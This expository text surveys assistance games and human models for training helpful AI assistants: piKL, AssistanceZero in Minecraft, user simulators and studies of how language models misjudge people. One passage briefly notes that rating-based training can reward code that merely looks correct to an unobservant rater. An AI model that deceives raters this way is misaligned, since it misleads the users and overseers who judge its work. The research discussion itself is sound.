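The method comes from *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), in which Jacob, Wu and colleagues wanted programs that play games as well as strong human players but in a human way. A program trained to imitate strong players usually plays worse than they do, perhaps because it doesn't look ahead as they do. A program that only maximises its score plays well but in ways people find strange.

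piKL gives the player a reward for scoring well and a penalty for departing from the clone. Let $\tau(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the clone takes action $a$, and $Q(s,a)$ the value that planning assigns to it. The best compromise is

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \tau(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A very large $\lambda$ gives back the clone, and a very small one gives a player who almost always takes the action with the highest value. If the clone chose at random, the formula would describe a Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta = 1/\lambda$.

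Planning corrects the clone's clumsiness but preserves its conventions, which is what an assistant needs from a human model. Suppose the clone wanders about 80 per cent of the time and places the next block 20 per cent of the time, although placing it is worth 1 point more. With $\lambda = 1$, the piKL person places the block 40 per cent of the time, and with $\lambda = 0.25$, 93 per cent. If the choice is instead between two equally useful blocks, and the clone picks the left one 80 per cent of the time, the piKL person also picks it 80 per cent of the time for any $\lambda$, because the equal values cancel.

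In chess, a clone of players rated 1900 to 1999 predicted 53.2 per cent of their moves exactly, and adding a search of this kind raised that to 54.3 per cent. In Go, the search raised the share from 57.8 to 58.5 per cent. These gains are small, but the clones also played much better with the search, winning more than 85 per cent of their games against the clones without it. In Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayal, Jacob and colleagues found a setting of the search that predicted people about as well as the clone did and scored 1.4 times as much as the clone.

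Laidlaw and colleagues used a tree search that approximates the same compromise. They tried three strengths of penalty and chose the middle one. The weakest penalty produced a model that built faster than real people and fit their actions less well, while the strongest produced one that built too slowly. The close match to human speed is therefore partly a result of tuning. But the model also predicted people's actions nearly as well as the best clone did, so matching human speed did not require much worse predictions.

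### Swapping partners

Laidlaw and colleagues then trained one assistant with each of the eight human models and tested each assistant with all eight. The table shows how many blocks two of the human models, both trained on all the sessions, had to place or break.

| Human model used to train the assistant | Actions by the piKL person | Actions by the clone |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 250 | 200 |
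| PPO | 230 | 191 |
| AlphaZero | 215 | 192 |
| Clones | 204–208 | 163–166 |
| piKL | 183–192 | 159–171 |

Assistants trained with a reward-maximising model of a person helped least, and their shortfall directly measures how much help is lost by assuming that people are nearly optimal. Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that the piKL models produce the best assistants. The results clearly support this when the partner is also a piKL model, but when the partner is a clone, assistants trained with clones do about as well. With only 100 games per pairing, differences of a few actions mean little. The case for piKL therefore depends partly on the evidence that piKL models build more like real people.

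Assistants that had trained with clones hindered one of the two reward-maximising partners, which needed 389 actions alone but between 507 and 537 with their help. No real person builds like that partner, but the result shows that an assistant can create work for someone whose habits it doesn't expect.

### Sixteen people and four ways to build

For the main comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues tested the AssistanceZero assistant trained with the piKL model of all the sessions against one trained by imitation, much as many language-model assistants are. The imitating assistant first learned to predict, without seeing the blueprint, a cloned builder's actions in 10,000 games. It then learned to imitate the experienced player who had helped in the recordings. When paired with the simulated piKL person, it reduced her actions only from 245 to 241. AssistanceZero reduced them to 179, 27 per cent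 fewer, and built about a quarter of the house.

The researchers then recruited 16 people. Each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it once alone, once with the imitator, once with AssistanceZero and once with an expert human helper, in an order that varied so that practice wouldn't favour any one of them. The participants didn't know what kind of partner they had, and none of the partners had seen the house before.

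| Partner | Average helpfulness rating, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Imitation-trained assistant | 1.7 ± 0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 ± 0.4 |
| Expert human | 4.0 ± 0.5 |

The ranges are 90 per cent confidence intervals. People also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone ($p < 0.05$, one-sided test). This is good evidence that a best response to a model learned from just five people can help others whose data were not used to train it.

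The comparison with imitation is less conclusive, because the imitator had only nine sessions of expert help to copy, whereas AssistanceZero could practise in simulation and learn from the score. The result shows that planning makes much better use of a few recordings, but an imitator with thousands of recordings of good helpers might do far better.

### Learning from corrections

Participants were particularly impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. In one example, it had built the stone walls one block too high. The person broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant then broke the rest.

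Nobody programmed this behaviour. In the training houses, the blocks along the top of a wall usually belong together, so evidence about one block is also evidence about the others. Suppose the assistant assigns a probability of 80 per cent to the extra row being correct. It expects the person to break a given block in the row 1 per cent of the time if the row is correct and 30 per cent of the time if it isn't. When she breaks one, the odds that the row is correct become $0.8 \times 0.01$ to $0.2 \times 0.3$, which is a probability of about 12 per cent. Breaking another block in the row is now worth about $0.88 - 0.12 = 0.76$ points on average.

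Corrections like this can help an assistant recover when it has become sure of the wrong goal, but it still needs a model of the human to interpret them. If the player breaks a correct block to climb through the wall, the assistant may take this as a correction and demolish the whole row. If she prefers to make all her corrections at the end, it may take her silence as approval and repeat the mistake elsewhere.

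### People who adapt to the assistant

In the formal model, the person's action depends only on the state of the building and her goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac note that her best action generally also depends on what the assistant believes. If the assistant has inferred the roof design, she should move on to the door, but if it hasn't, she should lay a few more roof blocks to make the pattern clear.

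The piKL model of a person can't reason this way, because it plans as if the assistant will do nothing. The clone may lead it to take some account of the assistant, since the clone has a memory and was trained partly on data from people who had a helper. But that helper was an experienced human, and people may treat a program differently.

A change in people's habits isn't necessarily bad. The assistant's policy stays fixed after training, and the two players share a reward, so any change that makes the user a better partner for this assistant raises the score. Milli and Dragan make this argument in the second line of their proof. For example, a user who learns that the assistant finishes roofs can start one and leave the rest to the assistant. The danger is that she changes in ways that don't suit this assistant, for example by bringing habits she learned with a different assistant. The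 study could show little of how habits change, since each participant built only one house with each partner.

Designers could record people who have adapted to one assistant and use the recordings to train the next. Repeating this might lead to an equilibrium, but it could be a poor one. If the first assistant ignores outlines, people will stop drawing them, so the new recordings will contain none and the next assistant can't learn what they mean. The sexton and the rider could reach a poor equilibrium in the same way.

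### People unlike the model

A best response can also exploit quirks that only the model has. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* describes this problem in Hanabi. A clone of human players scored 19.7 with a copy of itself, while an agent trained as a best response to the clone scored 23.2 with it. The paper suggests that the higher score may be a sign of overfitting. The agent may have found unusual moves that happen to make the clone play better but would only confuse a person. The clone has never seen such moves, so its reactions to them are arbitrary.

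The paper's remedy uses piKL three times. It first produces simulated people with a range of skill levels, then penalises the agent in training for moves that people wouldn't make, and finally lets the agent look ahead during the game to avoid serious blunders. Expert players averaged 22.2 points with this agent and 21.2 with the ordinary best response, in over 110 games each ($p = 0.097$). They had perfect games 32 per cent of the time with this agent and 23 per cent with the ordinary best response ($p = 0.058$). Both differences favour this agent, but neither is conclusive. The clone had also learned from about 235,000 games, so the ordinary best response already had a far better human model than 18 recordings could provide.

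An assistant can also help without inferring a specific goal. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained a programming assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. They used a language model to estimate how predictable each continuation was in programs that people had written. The assistant learned to suggest the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a threshold. With a threshold of 50 per cent, it suggests 13 words if each word is 95 per cent predictable, and nothing if the next word has a probability of only 40 per cent.

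In a study of 18 people, 78 per cent preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. Participants accepted its suggestions 31 per cent more often and deleted 26 per cent fewer of the characters they had accepted. In Minecraft, a similar assistant might finish a plain wall and stop where a window could go. It would still need to know what people usually build. Someone who wanted a gap in the middle of an otherwise ordinary wall would have to break the block it had placed there herself.

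## Chat assistants built on language models

A chat assistant often has to work out what someone wants from a vague first message. Laidlaw and colleagues end their Minecraft paper with an outline of how to train such an assistant by treating the conversation as an assistance game. In this game, the user and the assistant take turns writing messages until the user ends the conversation.

| Part of the game | In a conversation |
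|---|---|
| State | All the messages so far |
| Actions | The user's and the assistant's next messages |
| Hidden goal | A written description of the user's task |
| Human model | A language model that plays a person with that task, perhaps after extra training on real chats |
| Reward | A second language model's judgement, at the end, of whether the conversation completed the task |

For programming, the goal could instead be a set of tests that the finished code must pass. Laidlaw and colleagues present all this as future work and report no experiment with a language model, but other researchers have trained assistants using most of the same parts.

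### How this differs from training on ratings

Developers commonly train chat assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare replies to the same conversation, a reward model learns to predict which reply they prefer, and the assistant learns to write replies that score well. These replies are usually single messages, so this method gives the assistant little reason to ask a question now to help more later.

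Suppose a user asks an assistant to shorten a report. There is a 60 per cent chance that she wants a light edit and a 40 per cent chance that she wants a one-paragraph summary. The right result scores 1, the wrong one scores 0, and having to answer a question subtracts 0.2. An assistant that makes a light edit straight away scores 0.6 on average, while one that asks first scores $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$. Training on the score for the whole conversation therefore favours asking the question. A rater who sees only the next message has to compare a question with a finished edit, and may well prefer the edit.

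Laidlaw and colleagues also expect the game to reduce the assistant's incentive to deceive. A rater who doesn't notice a bug will reward code that merely looks correct. In the game, the reward depends on how well the assistant completes the user's task, not on her approval, so tests she can't see would still catch the bug.

This only works if the judge measures what the user wants. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers of an airline or a shop and get help from an AI agent. A program then checked whether the agent had left the company's database in the expected state. The customers considered the task a success in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that the program marked as failures, and a failure or only a partial success in 33 per cent of those it marked as successes.

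Some of these customers may have been wrong, for example because they didn't notice that the agent had changed the wrong booking. A hidden check is meant to catch such mistakes. But the program also gave no credit for correct solutions that its designers hadn't thought of, and an assistant trained on its verdicts would learn to avoid those solutions.

### What language models assume about people

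If a language model simulates the user, its errors about people become part of the human model. The assistant is also a language model, so it may make the same errors about real users.

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, tested these ideas with 9,831 choices between gambles, such as \$5 for certain or a 50 per cent chance of \$10. They asked five language models which gamble a person would choose, then compared the answers with people's actual choices and with the rule of always taking the gamble with the highest average payout. The table gives correlations for models that were told to reason step by step before answering.

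| Who predicted or chose | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with the highest average payout |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| People | – | 0.48 |

All five models predicted that people would follow the rule much more closely than people do. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, its predictions were closer to the choices people had made.

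Reasoning made the models better at predicting which gambles were more popular, but often worse at predicting how popular they were. It raised the average squared error in three of the four models that Liu and colleagues tested with and without reasoning. Without reasoning, a model's answers to the same question varied, so repeated answers gave a rough estimate of how divided people were. Reasoning removed almost all of this variation. If 70 per cent of people choose a gamble, a model that predicts everyone will choose it has a squared error of 0.09, compared with 0.01 for one that predicts 60 per cent.

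An assistant that assumes a user cares only about average payouts could draw the wrong conclusions about her. Suppose she pays £60 to insure a phone that she has a 5 per cent chance of losing. Under that assumption, the insurance makes sense only if the phone is worth more than $60/0.05 = £1{,}200$ to her. The assistant might then recommend an expensive replacement, when the phone is worth £600 to her and she dislikes risk.

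Liu and colleagues also tested how models infer preferences from choices. They asked the models to rank 47 choices between sets of sweets by how strongly each one indicated that someone liked a particular sweet. For example, taking one sweet over a bag of two others is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else was on offer. The correlation between GPT-4o's ranking and people's was 0.97, and both rankings were close to the inferences of a model that assumes noisily rational choice. When the choices were between electric shocks, the correlation with people was 0.87.

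People, too, interpret others as more rational than they are. Liu and colleagues conclude that language models match people's expectations of one another better than people's actual behaviour. This could help an assistant when a user words a request carefully, because the user expects the assistant to read it as another person would, and the shared assumption helps them coordinate. It is a disadvantage when the assistant has to learn from behaviour that the user never meant as a message, such as buying insurance.

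### Tests of newer models

Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* describes a later study that used guessing games, such as one in which each player tries to guess two thirds of the average guess. According to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*, the models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. They often lost because they overestimated how logically people would play. If the other players' guesses average 36, the target is 24, and a model that guesses 5 on the assumption that everyone will reason further will probably lose.

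*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) had newer models play this game against recorded human players. Claude Opus 5 won 16 per cent of its sessions and GPT-5.6 Sol 10 per cent, and none of the 20 models tested won more than 17 per cent. A player's chance of winning also depends on how many others are in the session, so these figures alone don't show that the models overestimated people.

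BehaviorBench shows more clearly that general-purpose models predict too little variation among people. Across nine tasks, the six leading general-purpose models reproduced only 53 to 70 per cent of the standard deviation in people's responses. Of the six, Claude Opus 5 came closest to the human average but had the narrowest spread. A designer who used it to simulate users would see enough typical users but too few unusual ones.

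Most other recent studies examine models' own choices. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tested language models on operations management experiments in which people had ordered stock or forecast demand. The models showed the same biases as people, but to a lesser degree. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that leading models fall into two groups in how they make risky choices, and that training in mathematical reasoning seems to determine a model's group.

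A model can also make human-like choices for different reasons than people do. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models choose between a standard and a more expensive version of a product. On average, the models chose the expensive version more than twice as often when the purchase was framed as a pleasure as when it was framed as a practical necessity. People shift in the same direction, and the paper tested the theory that they do so because they start to care more about quality and less about price. Only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and framing showed both changes. A model used to simulate shoppers could therefore respond realistically to the framing but unrealistically to a discount.

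None of these studies repeats Liu and colleagues' main comparison using a model from 2026. They give reasons to expect that newer models still misjudge people, but they don't show whether those models overestimate people's rationality as much as GPT-4o did.

### Models fitted to psychological experiments

Another possible human model is Centaur, a language model that researchers trained further on records of people's choices in psychological experiments. In BehaviorBench, it reproduced 93 per cent of the spread in human responses. It ranked second of the 20 models at matching the distribution of responses across a population, but 18th at predicting what a particular person would do.

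A realistic range of simulated users prepares an assistant for the people it will meet, but the assistant also has to interpret each user's actions to help her. For example, a model can predict exactly how many people use each of two opposite codes without being able to identify which one a particular user follows.

Huang and colleagues trained two general-purpose models on about 650,000 examples from economic games, personality surveys and research papers. The models' match to the population improved by 46 to 63 per cent, but their predictions of individuals improved by only 4 to 12 per cent. Individuals are hard to predict even with the best models. When models predicted a player's next number between 0 and 100 from her earlier rounds of a game, the smallest average error was 17.7.

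Centaur's training data also differ from chat. In most psychological experiments, researchers set the task and the possible answers, whereas a chat user decides what to ask for, how much to explain and when to give up. Centaur may therefore be more useful for modelling people's choices than for writing a simulated user's messages.

### Simulated users are too easy to help

Zhou and colleagues had 31 language models play the same customers as their human participants, on the same 165 tasks and with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of the tasks with people, but its success rate was higher with most general-purpose models, reaching up to 77.8 per cent.

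The simulated customers were more polite than real people and gave more information at once. About 29 per cent of people's messages were short, compared with 1 per cent of GPT-4o's. A person might say only that she needs help with a return, while a simulated customer gives a full name, email address, order number and date of purchase. People sometimes complained when the agent made a mistake, whereas simulated customers tended to try another approach without complaining. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) reports similar differences in ordinary conversations, where simulated users wrote longer messages, disclosed more and were more easily satisfied.

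Such a simulator could teach an assistant to ask too many questions. In the example of the report, asking scores 0.8 if the user always answers clearly. Suppose instead that she does so with probability $p$, and that otherwise the assistant has to guess after all. Asking then scores

$$p + 0.6(1-p) - 0.2 = 0.4 + 0.4p,$$

which is better than the 0.6 for editing straight away only if $p$ is above one half. An assistant trained with a simulator that always answers would ask everyone, including people who find the question annoying and ignore it.

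*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compares whole populations of real and simulated users. The researchers took 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, worked out what each user wanted, and gave these goals to 24 simulators. A language model described each user's behavior, including how they made requests and reacted to answers. The researchers then grouped similar descriptions and measured how much the distributions of real and simulated users across the groups differed. A score of zero would mean the two distributions were identical.

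| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.43 | 0.61 |

Part of this gap may come from the assistants rather than the users, because the simulated users talked to a newer assistant than the real users did, and people behave differently when they get better answers. But the simulators all talked to the same assistant, so the large differences between them must come from the simulators themselves.

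*Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) trained a small model, UserLM-8b, to write the user's side of real conversations. The model came closest to real users on the writing tasks, although some of the test conversations may have been in its training data. When it played a customer in Zhou and colleagues' study, it scored 62 out of 100 for overall similarity to people, compared with 76 for the best simulator and 93 for people compared with one another. It sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Zhou and colleagues think it could not follow the detailed instructions for playing a customer. A model that writes like a typical user can therefore still be a poor substitute for a user with a specific goal.

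More capable models are not reliably better at playing users. Outside the GPT series, Zhou and colleagues found no consistent link between a model's capability and how well it played a user, and *OmniSimulator* (2026) reports that letting models reason before they answered brought little or no improvement. Training a model to be a good assistant may make it worse at playing a user. In a preliminary test by Mehri and colleagues, a small model resembled real users more closely before it was trained as an assistant than afterwards.

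Instructions don't easily correct this. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how people had differed from simulators, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Mehri and colleagues had more success combining two simulators that behaved differently. The mixture was closer to real users than either simulator alone.

### How the simulated user changes the assistant

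Training with simulated users can produce an assistant that people prefer. *CollabLLM* (2025) describes a method that simulates how a conversation might continue after each possible reply and rewards the replies that lead to better results later. In a study with 201 people, the method raised users' satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and reduced the time they spent by 10.4 per cent.

How much an assistant improves depends on the simulated user it trains with. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same small assistant with different simulators and kept everything else the same. Each simulator received a description of what the user wanted, which the assistant couldn't see. After at most five exchanges, two language models that could see the description rated the conversation. This setup is very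 close to the game Laidlaw and colleagues outlined.

Three of the simulators were language models told to play a user. The first invented the whole conversation, the second began with a real user's opening message, and the third was also given a personality trait, such as impatience. The fourth was the same language model trained on the users' side of real conversations. The table shows how the assistants did on a benchmark made from other conversations in the same collection. Each request in the benchmark comes with a checklist for judging the reply.

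| Simulated user in training | Checklist items satisfied | Comparisons won against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – |
| Role-play | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-play with a real first message | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-play with personalities | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Trained on real users' messages | 61.5% | 68.4% |

Suh and colleagues then had 283 people compare the assistants. The one trained with real users' messages won 58.1 per cent of its comparisons with the untrained assistant. The one trained with role-play won only 50.6 per cent, so people barely preferred it to the untrained assistant, although it had learned to score better with its simulated partner. Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents had failed in the same way in Overcooked.

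The results with people also show that gains on the benchmark can be misleading. Suh and colleagues' role-play assistant improved on the benchmark but not with people. In October 2026, *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* reported that every assistant trained with simulated users did better on the same benchmark than the original assistant, by an amount that depended on the simulator.

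Making the simulator larger helped more when it had learned from real users. When Suh and colleagues increased the size of the trained simulator from 7 to 32 billion parameters, the assistant's win rate over the untrained assistant rose from 67.9 to 75.0 per cent. With a role-playing simulator, going from 14 to 32 billion raised it only from 60.0 to 63.3 per cent. A larger model is presumably better at learning how people write, but without examples it may just get better at playing an unrealistic user.

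The choice of simulator mattered most for creative writing, role-playing and editing. In maths and programming, the difference was too small to be statistically significant. Suh and colleagues suggest that those tasks depend more on finding the correct answer than on understanding what the user wants. A better human model therefore probably helps most where goals are hard to state, which is also where a judge is most likely to be wrong.

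The goals in this experiment were hidden only to a limited extent, because a language model had inferred each one from a whole real conversation. Anything the user wanted but never mentioned, perhaps because the assistant never asked, would be missing from the description. The simulated user couldn't reveal it, and the judges couldn't reward an assistant for finding it out.

### Shorthand between a user and an assistant

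Two people who keep referring to the same thing usually shorten its name. A colleague who first asks for "the sales table with the regions down the side" may soon ask for "the regions table", and later just "the usual". The short names work because both people remember the earlier conversations.

Language models don't seem to form conventions with a partner naturally. In *Talk Less, Interact Better* (2024), Yilun Hua and Yoav Artzi tested models that accept images in repeated games where one player describes a picture and the other picks it out. Some models could understand a partner's descriptions as they became shorter, but they didn't shorten their own unless the researchers gave them very explicit instructions. A 2025 follow-up trained language models on examples of people forming such conventions, which significantly improved the models' ability to form them.

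Understanding a user's shorthand matters more for an assistant than inventing its own. But if the assistant keeps using the full description, the user may not realise that it has understood the short one, and may keep writing more than she needs to. In the 50-round test, GPT-5 formed conventions with copies of itself but not with people, which suggests that adapting to a human partner is a separate skill.

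The training methods above do little to teach this skill. Suh and colleagues' conversations last at most five exchanges, and each has a different goal, so an assistant gains nothing by remembering what a particular user means by "the usual". A game in which the same simulated user returned with new tasks would reward the assistant for remembering. The simulated user would then need its own shorthand, preferably learned from people who had used an assistant for a long time.

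### Whether the theory of assistance games is needed

Chat assistants may not need the theory of assistance games. It was too difficult to apply to large models, and by 2022 developers had settled on RLHF, a much cruder method. RLHF has no second player and no explicit estimate of what the user might want, but it produced assistants that many people found useful. Meanwhile, theoretical work on assistance games mostly produced small examples, and many researchers lost interest in formal models of how machines learn rewards.

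The recent experiments with simulated users don't clearly count against this view. Suh and colleagues describe their method as ordinary reinforcement learning in which the user is part of the environment. They didn't need to find an equilibrium or prove anything about one.

Supporters can answer that this is an assistance game with the human policy held fixed, whatever its designers call it. Laidlaw and colleagues think such games could replace RLHF, and they cite Stuart Russell's argument that assistance games could be central to keeping superintelligent AI under control. Russell coauthored both their paper and the 2016 paper. Work on the theory also continues, including the 2026 guarantees for repeated play.

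The Minecraft assistant weakens the objection that assistance games can't be scaled up. But its possible goals were all arrangements of blocks, and a program could score each action exactly. Conversations pose two problems that faster planning would not solve. They have no such list of possible goals, and the score depends on a judge that may disagree with the user.

The evidence from chat supports parts of the proposal more than the theory as a whole. Rewarding entire conversations helps, and so does using a human model learned from real people. A designer could have discovered both without game theory, and Zhou and colleagues use a robotics term for the gap between simulated and real users.

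The theory may be more useful for explaining how users adapt to their assistants, which current methods leave out. Suh and colleagues' simulator is based on conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024. People who had learned that those assistants rarely asked questions may have written long, complete requests, and a simulator that copies them will understate the value of a new assistant's questions.
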